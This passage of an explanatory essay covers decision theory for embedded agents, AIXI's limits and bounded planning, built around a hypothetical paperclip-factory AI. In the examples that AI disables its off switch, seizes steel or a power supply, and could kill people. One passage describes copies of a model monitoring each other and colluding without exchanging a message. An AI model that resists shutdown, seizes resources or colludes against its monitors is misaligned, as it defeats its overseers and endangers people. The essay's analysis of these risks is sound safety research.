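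Emmy can't calculate the expected utility of an action she is certain she won't take. The formula uses P(o | a), the probability of action a and outcome o together divided by the probability of a. Suppose Emmy runs the paperclip factory and knows her code well enough to be certain that she will leave the off switch alone. The probability that she disables it is then 0, and so is the probability that she disables it and makes 990,000 paperclips. To evaluate that plan, she would have to divide 0 by 0, which is undefined.

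### Five dollars or ten

An agent could reason by logical proof instead, but then it may make a worse mistake. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and all it wants is money. Slightly simplified, the agent and its world are two short programs:

```
agent():
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and
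         if agent() = 10 then world() = y"
    if a proof turns up with x > y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

world():
    return agent()
```

Each program can refer to the other's code, and the agent tries the values 0, 5 and 10 for x and y. If it searches for long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though one would expect it to find no proof that the five is better and to take the ten by default.

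The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In words, if a system of logic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent searches for long enough to find it.
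2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the five.
3. The world pays 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true whatever follows it, and "the agent takes the ten" is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own system of logic can prove this, since it has the code of both programs.
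5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step of the proof is valid, but the claim about the ten-dollar bill is true only because the agent never takes the bill, and the agent never takes it because it has proved the claim. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help the agent, and because it never takes the bill, it never sees what would have happened if it had.

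Changing the search order helps in this small world. If the agent looks for any proof about its payoffs, trying short ones first, it takes the ten, because the true payoffs have very short proofs. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to calculate, so in a more complicated world the agent finds a spurious one first.

Giving the agent uncertainty often fails as well. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can repeat the same argument for the case in which it does. Or it may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then predicts what would happen to a damaged agent, expects a bad outcome and always turns left, even if the right-hand path is better.

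A more promising remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it learns from experience that the ten is worth more. This works for banknotes, but it would be dangerous to let an AI learn the effects of seizing a region's power supply by trying it.

A spurious proof could lead the factory AI to cause harm or to avoid it. Suppose the program disables the off switch instead of returning 5, and leaves the switch alone instead of returning 10. The AI could then prove that leaving the switch alone would yield no paperclips, and disable it, even if disabling it actually yielded fewer. If the two actions were swapped, it would leave the switch alone, so its choice would depend on which action the programmer happened to make the default.

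### What each decision theory holds fixed

Random trials also teach the wrong lesson when somebody can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A theft that happens at random may escape the prediction and pay well, whereas a settled habit of stealing would cost the agent the job. To evaluate the habit correctly, the agent has to decide whether the interviewer's prediction changes along with the action it is imagining. Three decision theories give different rules for this:

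- Causal decision theory holds fixed everything that the action does not cause, including the whole past and any prediction that somebody has already made.
- Evidential decision theory holds fixed only what the agent has already observed. It treats the action as a piece of news and revises every other belief accordingly, including beliefs about the past.
- Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats the choice as the output of a calculation. It changes that output wherever the calculation takes place, whether in the agent, in a copy or in a predictor's simulation, and holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on the output.

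The usual test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, from the closed box alone. It expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, from both boxes, so it takes only the closed box.

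A causal agent treats the contents of the closed box as already fixed. If the million is there with probability q, the closed box is worth $1,000,000 × q and both boxes together are worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both whatever q is. A functional agent reasons that the predictor ran the same calculation the agent is running now, so it gets the same figures as the evidential agent and takes only the closed box.

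Causal theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that causal theory is correct for an agent separate from the world it models, because its actions come from outside that world. It argues for evidential theory for an embedded agent, whose decision is one more event in the universe. The paper also identifies the weak point of functional theory, which depends on what would be true if a fixed calculation had given a different result. No accepted mathematics answers questions like what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54.

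### The factory with and without a predictor

Suppose that nobody predicts or copies the factory AI, and that its choice isn't evidence of anything else that matters. All three decision theories then give an expected output of 950,000 paperclips for running the factory as usual and 990,000 for the harmful plan of disabling the off switch first. The AI therefore disables the switch whichever theory it follows.

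A predictor can make the theories disagree. Suppose the owners, before they switch the AI on, run a copy of it in a simulated factory. If the copy disables the off switch, they install the AI in a small factory, and otherwise in a full-size one. The simulation predicts the AI's choice correctly with probability 0.9, and these invented figures show the expected paperclips:

| | Full-size factory | Small factory |
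|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 950,000 | 260,000 |
| Disable the switch | 990,000 | 300,000 |

If the AI can't tell which factory it is in, a causal agent disables the switch, because this adds 40,000 paperclips in either one. An evidential agent expects 881,000 paperclips (0.9 × 950,000 + 0.1 × 260,000) from leaving the switch alone and 369,000 (0.1 × 990,000 + 0.9 × 300,000) from disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. A functional agent does the same. Both would still do so if the simulation were right only about 53 per cent of the time.

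Now suppose the AI and its simulated copy can both see that the factory is full-size. The evidential agent disables the switch too, because it already knows where the owners have put it and its action gives it no further evidence about that. The functional agent still leaves the switch alone, because the simulation tested exactly what it does when it sees a full-size factory. If it found itself in a small factory, a case the owners hadn't simulated, it would disable the switch.

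So a prediction can restrain some agents that would otherwise do harm, but only because of how the owners respond to it. Similar reasoning can also work against the owners. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two identical copies of an agent each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Causal agents betray each other, while evidential agents cooperate because each expects its copy to choose as it does. The paper presents this cooperation as a way for AI agents built on the same model to coordinate. If a company used one copy of a model to report on another, both could reason the same way and keep quiet without exchanging a message.

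### The anvil problem

AIXI, like Alexei, avoids the puzzle about its own actions by being outside its environment, but this means it can't represent itself as part of the world. *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them can contain the process that chooses its actions. The formula also assumes that AIXI will continue to choose the best action after the anvil lands.

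But AIXI can predict that its rewards will end. Some of the programs it uses to make predictions never output another percept, so the probabilities it assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, and proves that for a value-maximising agent, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 for ever. That is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best possible if they lie between −1 and 0, in which case an agent that knows its environment will seek death.

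So AIXI can represent the end of its rewards, but not a change in the calculation that picks its actions. It may also learn about the danger too late. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't, and it can take a fatal action only once. A commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed this with Hutter reported that Hutter expects no trouble in practice, because an agent will model itself by watching its own actions through its camera.

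*Anvil Problem* also mentions the argument that a careful redefinition of AIXI might be enough. One version recalculates what it would have done at each past step and attributes any difference from what it actually did to the environment. If engineers tampered harmlessly with its hardware, it could learn that interfering with that hardware spoils its results, and infer that an anvil would spoil them permanently.

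AIXI still isn't indifferent to an off switch that it expects to end its rewards, even though it can't represent itself as the machine the switch controls.

### Attempts to repair the ideal

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have committed to before it made its observations. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory with a card game. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is high. Alice pays p² dollars, and Bob does best by stating his honest estimate. When Alice has a low card, she would like to show it and pay nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high and she pays a dollar for each high card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half every time and she pays 25 cents, so an updateless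 Alice hides even a low card.

The theory defines a choice in many problems with predictors, but only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. An embedded agent must be able to think of new possibilities, and its earlier self can't have planned for them. Combining updateless choice with uncertainty about logic and mathematics is also an open problem.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has worked on Emmy's other difficulty, that the true world isn't among her hypotheses. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), she describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for analysing learning agents without assuming that the true world is among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions and picks the action with the best worst case, so a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. Infra-Bayesian physicalism,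 which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, adds hypotheses about which computations the physical world is running, and these computations can include the agent's own.

This gives a mathematical meaning to the idea that a world contains the agent. Someone still has to choose the sets, and nobody has turned the theory into a practical algorithm for a general agent. Caution about the worst case also doesn't guarantee restraint. If the factory AI thinks that seizing the power supply has between a 0.05 and 0.6 chance of success, the worst case is 500,000 paperclips, and it rejects the plan. But if the chance that the owners shut it down could be anything up to 0.5, the worst case for running the factory as usual is 750,000. Disabling the switch still yields 990,000, so the AI disables it.

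Other researchers have tried to place AIXI itself inside the world, which requires hypotheses that can contain the agent. They often use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may also use the oracle, prints 1 with a probability above some threshold. If a program queried the oracle about itself and then did the opposite, any fixed answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. For example, if the query is whether this program prints 1 more than half the time, the oracle answers yes half the time, and the program then prints 1 exactly half the time.

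Reflective AIXI draws its hypotheses from programs with such an oracle, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this an excellent approach, partly because a computer could approximate it ever more closely. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the agent would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

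Wyeth and Hutter analysed a simpler design, joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Each action then counts as evidence for the hypotheses that predicted it, which makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential agent. They proved that it can fail to learn a trivial environment in which every reward repeats the agent's last action. The failure requires a specially constructed sequence of actions that no program could generate. Joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence, so we don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic computable environment, but Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it also learns environments that involve chance.

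A reflective oracle helps here too. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Joint AIXI fails on this pattern, with actions as the odd bits and rewards as the even ones. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns such partial rules, including rules that fix only the probabilities of the next bit. These theorems are about prediction, so someone would still have to prove that an agent using the predictor chooses well.

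*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* comes closest to giving a full rule for choosing actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes that it takes the action and gives more weight to the universes in which it would. Because the agent is uncertain which program it is running, it can treat "what if I acted otherwise?" as a question about which universe it is in, without supposing that a fixed calculation had a different result. The paper also defines a universal predictor that can model agents that use the same predictor, and proves that such agents eventually choose almost optimally given their own beliefs.

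Those beliefs can still be badly wrong. The dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter constructed have a stronger form here, because an embedded agent may treat any departure from its policy as evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe. The agents are also impossible to compute, and they predict one another consistently only if they all share one oracle. How such an agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure remains an open question.

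### Acting without a solution

A sceptic such as Kruel could conclude that the argument for the danger doesn't define the machine it is about. The argument concerns a machine that maximises expected utility in our world, and theorists don't agree on what that means when the machine is part of it. This is a fair objection to presenting a theorem about AIXI as a prediction about real computers. It is also a fair objection to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must approach some known ideal, because nobody has fully defined the ideal for agents like Emmy.

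But the puzzles don't show that real machines will be unable to act. Demski and Garrabrant write that they aren't worried that intelligent machines will have trouble inferring their own actions. They study the five-and-ten problem because it exposes a gap in our understanding of choice. People take the ten dollars without difficulty. Someone imagining taking the five may think "I'd have to be blind!" but still sees that it is the worse option. People are embedded agents too, and some have seized factories and whole countries without having solved these problems.

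Engineers avoid this difficulty by deciding for themselves where the agent ends and the world it predicts begins. A chess program treats its next move as a free input to the rules of chess and does not model how its circuits produce that move. An AI could use a model of a factory in the same way, and that would be enough to compare an outcome of 950,000 paperclips with one of 990,000. Such a model can mislead the AI when somebody predicts its choice or when an action damages its own hardware, but most plans involve neither. A more pressing limit for a real machine is how many plans it can examine before it has to act.

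## Planning with limited computing power

If the factory AI can give any of 20 commands at each step of a 50-step plan, it has 20⁵⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁶⁵. Even on a computer that evaluated a billion billion plans per second, Karnofsky's loop would need about 10⁴⁷ seconds to evaluate them all and reach `report`, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

Even large increases in computing power extend an exhaustive search by only a few steps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that "effective compute", which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, but an exhaustive search with 20 options per step could then look fewer than eight steps further ahead.

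Any real machine is a bounded agent, meaning that its computing power, memory and time are limited. It examines only a tiny fraction of its possible plans, so how it chooses which ones to examine is part of its decision procedure.

### How hard planning is

Planning can be easy even when there are many possible plans. A navigation app, for example, finds the shortest route without trying every route. Complexity theory studies how the work grows with the size of the problem when the best possible method is used. A standard test case is STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 that represents the world as a list of true-or-false facts and each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. As *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) explains, this means that a computer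 can solve it using memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and that every other problem solvable within such a memory limit can be translated into it. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to take exponential time, but nobody has proved it.

The factory AI also can't see everything in the factory. Finding the best policy under partial observation is PSPACE-complete too, if the number of steps is fixed. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) lists results showing that no fast general method can guarantee even an approximation unless P = PSPACE, which few experts believe. Without a limit on the number of steps, no program can solve every case, however long it runs. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains intuitively that a finite set of states allows infinitely many probability distributions over them,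 so the agent may have to search infinitely many plans before it learns whether a solution exists. Planning for several agents that each see only part of the world is harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that no method can solve that problem in polynomial time.

These results concern the hardest cases and methods that must never fail. Planning programs still work well in many domains, and *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports Bylander's explanation that they exploit the structure of the particular domain. Similarly, solving chess on boards of any size takes exponential time, yet chess programs beat every human without having solved the game. An AI trying to obtain a city's steel would also need only a good enough plan, without proof that no better one existed. So the complexity results rule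 out the literal loop and any claim that an AI will find the best plan for every goal, but they don't rule out a very capable planner.

### How working planners avoid the full search

A planner can save work by looking fewer steps ahead or by considering fewer options at each step. If it stops early, it needs a heuristic, which is an estimate of how good the situation is at that point. In classical planning, the heuristic often comes from solving a simplified problem. FF, a planner that Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, simplifies the problem by ignoring that actions can make facts false, so a factory that has used up its steel still has it. FF can solve this easier problem quickly, and it uses the length of the solution as a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. Other programs train a neural network to estimate the final result directly.

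DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which plays chess, shogi and Go, combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move, which amounts to a guess about what is worth considering, and an estimate of who will win. The search repeats these steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree of moves examined so far, always taking the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and c is a constant.
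2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree, add it and run the network on it.
3. Take the network's estimate of the winner as the result, without playing the game out.
4. Update the averages of all the moves on the path.

When the rounds run out, AlphaZero plays a move it has tried often, usually the one it has tried most. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions per second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined about 60 million. MuZero, its successor, doesn't need the rules because it learns a world model that predicts only what the search uses, namely rewards, likely moves and the value of a position.

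The formula can keep an unusual action out of the search. Suppose c is 1, an ordinary command has an average result of 0.5, and the only alternative is the first step of a seizure. If untried actions start with Q = 0 and the network assigns that step a probability of 0.001, the search first tries it after about 250,000 rounds. If the probability is 0.02, the search first tries it after about 720. AlphaZero ran 800 rounds per move during training, and a search of that length would try the step in the second case but not in the first.

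Robots and industrial plants often use model-predictive control. The planner works out a short plan, carries out its first step, observes the result and plans again. Replanning corrects prediction errors before they accumulate, unless the first step does damage that no later step can undo. A planner with a short horizon can also miss plans whose benefits come late. If seizing resources takes 15 steps before it yields a single paperclip, a planner that looks 10 steps ahead counts the plan's drawbacks but none of its benefits, unless its value estimate gives credit for progress.

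One way to find the short plan is the cross-entropy method, which samples many plans, keeps the few per cent with the highest scores, samples new plans similar to those, and repeats. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) showed that when luck affects the scores, this method favours plans whose best results are very good, rather than maximising expected utility. Suppose the seizure has a 0.05 chance of success, half the sampled plans are seizures (plan C), and the other half disable the off switch and run the factory (plan B). The planner scores each sample by one simulated run, so 2.5 per cent of the samples are lucky seizures with a score of ten million. If it keeps the top 2 per cent, it keeps only seizures. It ends up choosing plan C, with an expected 500,000 paperclips, over plan B, with 990,000. The utility function doesn't reward risk-taking,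 so the preference for plan C comes entirely from the search. The paper also provides a variant of the method that corrects this bias.

Planning at several levels of detail saves the most computation. If the AI divides its 50 steps into five stages and has 20 options for each stage, there are 3.2 million outlines. Filling in one outline takes five searches of 20¹⁰ plans each, or about 5 × 10¹³ plans in total, compared with 10⁶⁵ for searching all 50 steps at once. But an outline leaves out details that people care about. The lower level could fill in "secure more power" with a supply contract or a seizure, and a planner that checks only whether the stage succeeded won't distinguish between them.

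All these planners are programs that somebody wrote, though a neural network may also learn to plan internally.

### Approximations of AIXI

AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI that Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, limits each candidate program to l bits and t computing steps per turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. AIXItl first goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proved never to overestimate their average reward. Each turn, it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, it does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

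Unlike AIXI's calculation, this one always finishes, but it takes about 2^l × t steps per turn. If l is only 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, 2^l is already about 10³⁰. Searching for the proofs takes even longer. Hutter wrote that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that runs on a desktop computer. It replaces AIXI's sum over all futures with Monte Carlo tree search, and the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A technique called context tree weighting can average these models with little computation. The agent wasn't told the rules of any task, but with enough experience and search it came close to the best possible play on eight small problems, including tic-tac-toe against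 a random opponent and a simplified poker.

One of the eight problems tests planning in particular. The agent sits in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. It can hear the tiger only while seated, and it must stand up before opening a door. The tree search used 25,000 simulated futures and 12.6 seconds per action, and averaged 3.97 points per turn. A simpler planner, which compared first moves by following each with random actions, averaged −0.97. On most of the other problems the simpler planner did about as well as the tree search, which Veness and colleagues attribute to the modest difficulty of their tests.

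They also tried a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. An agent with such a world model couldn't represent a power grid, so it couldn't plan to seize one.

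*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which avoids exhaustive search in another way. It learns to predict its own future behaviour and evaluates each action assuming it will then behave as predicted. Under suitable assumptions, it eventually does as well as AIXI if it explores enough. But it would still have to weigh all the environments and policies it considers possible.

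### Whether the harmful plan comes up at all

A bounded agent can choose a harmful plan only if it generates the plan, predicts its results well enough, and scores it highest among the plans it has generated. The full loop always meets the first condition because it generates every plan. A bounded agent may not generate the plan, so even if seizing the steel would produce the most paperclips, it doesn't follow that the AI will seize the steel.

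Suppose the AI draws plans at random and chooses the one that scores highest. Suppose also that each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the seizure, which outscores every other plan. The probability of drawing the seizure at least once in n draws is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 1 per cent for 100 draws, 63 per cent for 10,000 and more than 99.99 per cent for 100,000. More computing power can therefore take the AI from almost never choosing the seizure to almost always choosing it, even if its goal and world model stay the same.

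If a company tests the AI on 50 decisions with 100 draws each, there is a 61 per cent chance that the seizure never comes up. Once the AI is in use, the seizure is almost certain to come up at least once in 1,000 such decisions.

The sampler's training can greatly change how often it proposes a seizure. A sampler trained on ordinary factory plans will rarely propose one, but a language model that drafts plans may do so more often, because its training text includes plenty of theft and conquest. If the sampler then learns from its own highest-scoring plans, as AlphaZero's network learns from its searches, a rare proposal becomes common once the search has found it. If its frequency doubled with each round of training, ten rounds would raise it from one in 10,000 to about one in ten.

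Feedback on parts of a plan helps the search too. If the seizure requires three unusual steps and the sampler proposes each with probability 1/20, all three come up together once in 8,000 draws on average. If the score rises after each correct step, the search needs only about 20 draws per step, or 60 in all. Gaining extra electricity or access to another computer could raise the score in this way, because each is useful for many plans.

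Engineers can lower the chance that the AI finds a destructive plan by restricting what the sampler proposes or by giving the AI less time, though a filter blocks only the destructive plans it can detect. But an AI whose ordinary plans keep failing will continue sampling and reach stranger proposals.

The second condition requires the world model to predict that the plan will produce paperclips, but it doesn't have to predict that people will die. If the model overestimates the seizure's chance of success, the AI may attempt a seizure that fails.

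### Overrated plans

Overestimates like this become more likely when a planner picks the plan with the highest prediction from many. Suppose every plan would yield 950,000 paperclips, and the world model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 20,000. The highest of 100 predictions will be about 1,000,000 on average, and the highest of 10,000 about 1,027,000. The larger search increases the average overestimate from about 50,000 to 77,000 without producing any more paperclips. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

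The optimiser's curse biases a planner toward strange plans, because its model learns from ordinary situations and makes larger errors elsewhere. Suppose the planner compares 100 ordinary plans, which would each yield 950,000 paperclips, with 100 strange plans, which would each yield 900,000. If the model's estimates have a standard deviation of 5,000 for the ordinary plans and 50,000 for the strange ones, the highest estimate will be about 962,500 for an ordinary plan and about 1,025,000 for a strange one. The planner therefore picks the strange plan and makes 50,000 fewer paperclips than it would have with an ordinary one.

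An AI that acts on flukes in its world model will often fail, which is some reassurance to sceptics. But a failed attempt to take over a power supply can also kill people, and an AI that learns from its failures will fail less often. Designers can reduce the AI's tendency to act on flukes by marking down predictions in proportion to their uncertainty. AIXItl's rule against exaggerated claims is a stricter version of the same idea, but the proofs it requires make it impractical.

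### Two designs for a whole agent

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a complete architecture in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) calls such systems "objective-driven" and treats planning as minimising an energy, a number that is lower for better outcomes. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. The actor adjusts the sequence until the predicted cost stops falling. The agent then carries out the first action and starts again. Another module, the configurator, sets up the others for each task.

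LeCun's design is model-predictive control with learned parts. It plans by improving a first guess, so it finds a harmful plan if a series of small improvements leads to one. LeCun left open how the configurator learns to split a task into subgoals, and the slides list learning hierarchical plans as a research goal.

The cost module has a trainable critic, which predicts future costs, and a fixed "intrinsic cost", which engineers write and which plays roughly the part of innate drives in humans. LeCun suggested that the right intrinsic costs would make such machines steerable and even empathetic. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepts that this may be possible, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem. A cost for damage or a flat battery is easy to write, because a sensor can measure either. A cost for other people's suffering has the same difficulty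 as a paperclip count for AIXI, because it has to recognise suffering inside a world model that the machine learns later. An agent with only the easy costs would have no reason to spare anyone who got in its way. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might solve the problem Byrnes raised, and also recommends studying such designs as practice, even to people who don't expect them to work.

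Byrnes described a brain-like AI in 2022. A "thought generator", which learns from scratch, proposes a thought, such as an idea for an action. "Thought assessors" predict what the thought would lead to, in terms that a fixed "steering subsystem" can use. The steering subsystem then approves the thought, so that it continues and may lead to action, or rejects it, so that the generator tries another. Because the agent assesses each thought as it arises, it can abandon a seizure when it first thinks of it, before working out a plan. That protects people only if the steering subsystem rejects the idea. Byrnes doesn't know how to write a steering subsystem that reliably would, and he considers how human social instincts work an open research problem. He also doesn't give an algorithm for the thought generator.

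### Theories of choice with limited computation

Standard probability theory assumes that an agent is certain of every logical truth, including the result of every calculation it could perform, which is impossible for an agent with limited computing power. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a replacement in *Logical Induction* (2016). *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains the method as a prediction market in which a contract on a mathematical statement pays out if somebody proves the statement, and the contract's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are programs, and the market sets its prices so that no fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If no fast program can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents on the dollar, since otherwise a trader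 could profit by betting on many such digits.

A logical inductor's beliefs become reasonable in the long run, but the theory doesn't predict what an agent will believe after an hour of computing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no upper bounds on a bounded reasoner's abilities and no useful estimates of how much computation a task needs.

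Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a long sequence of decisions. Each hypothesis recommends options and predicts their rewards. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. A computer with limited resources can meet this requirement, because the agent can learn from its record which recommendations bring high rewards instead of calculating the consequences of each option. But as with random trials in the five-and-ten problem, the agent would have to seize the power supply to learn whether doing so brings a high reward.

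Jessica Taylor's quantilizer deliberately limits the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a maximiser that trades on the stock market and whose objective gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the plans that human managers would write, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. The expected harm, however it is measured, is then at most 1/q times that of a random draw from the base distribution.

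If one plan in 10,000 is a seizure and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer chooses a seizure with a probability of at most 1 per cent. A maximiser that took 100,000 draws from the same distribution would almost certainly choose one. However, the quantilizer's plan is weaker on average, because it picks at random from the best 1 per cent of plans.

The guarantee weakens with repeated use, because a 1 per cent risk of harm per decision becomes a 63 per cent risk of at least one harmful outcome over 100 independent decisions. It also requires harmful plans to be so rare in the base distribution that multiplying their frequency by 100 is tolerable. If the possible harm is the death of everyone, very few distributions meet that requirement.

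### The objection from intractability

A more sweeping objection is that nobody can build a sufficiently capable AI in the first place. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data about what people do in different situations and access to any learning method, present or future. She only has to find, with some non-negligible probability, a program that gives human-like responses slightly more often than chance. The proof works by contradiction:

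1. Take a set of examples from an unknown source, with a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. An earlier theorem shows that deciding which is true is intractable.
2. Suppose a fast method could solve Dr Ingenia's problem. Run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones.
3. If the program beats chance, the first possibility is true, and if repeated attempts fail, the second is. The method would therefore solve the intractable problem quickly, so no such method exists.

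Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys", which may look impressive but will go wrong in exponentially many situations.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in the second step. That step lets the examples come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including ones designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a code. Human behaviour is a single, highly structured source, so a method could learn it and still fail on arbitrary codes. The same proof would also show that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, although networks have done so successfully since 2012. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for learning methods that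 suit it especially well.

This refutes the proof but not its conclusion. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human-like behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But even a sound proof would not rule out destructive choices, because an AI doesn't have to resemble people to make them. The factory AI could respond differently from a human in many situations and still find a plan that gets past its owners' defences.

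## Predicting destructive choices without naming the procedure

Many people who worry about advanced AI deny that they need to specify its decision procedure. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use a chess analogy to answer the objection that a superintelligent AI would be inherently unpredictable. A person playing against a program with enormous computing power can't predict its next move, but can predict with very high confidence that it will win. In their view, some properties of the outcome become easier to predict as a system becomes more powerful, even though its plans become harder to foresee.

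If the argument carries over to AI, it avoids most of the difficulties with limited computing power and with agents that are part of the world. A person can bet on a chess program to win without knowing how it searches or whether it has a correct theory of its own choices.

### What the chess forecast relies on

A spectator who bets on a chess program knows its goal. If half of all chess programs aimed to lose as quickly as possible, and nobody could tell which ones, a program's strength would be no reason to bet on it. The spectator also knows the program's record and the rules, which determine every legal move and define winning. In the Elo system, which rates players from their past games, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99.

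An AI more capable than any that exists has no record like the chess program's. The real world has no complete list of legal moves, and people disagree about what goal the AI would have. A more basic weakness of the analogy is that the spectator predicts only that the chess program will reach its goal. The matching prediction for the factory AI is that it will make a great many paperclips. The chess argument doesn't support the further prediction that people will die in the process, because that is a prediction about the AI's means.

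A strong chess program will usually protect its king and capture more pieces than it loses, because both help with almost any way of winning. These predictions about means are less reliable than the prediction that it will win, since a strong program gives up its queen whenever that leads to checkmate. They also depend on the goal. In losing chess, where players win by getting rid of all their pieces, extra pieces are a disadvantage. Predicting an AI's means without knowing its goal therefore requires a reason to think that some means help with nearly every goal.

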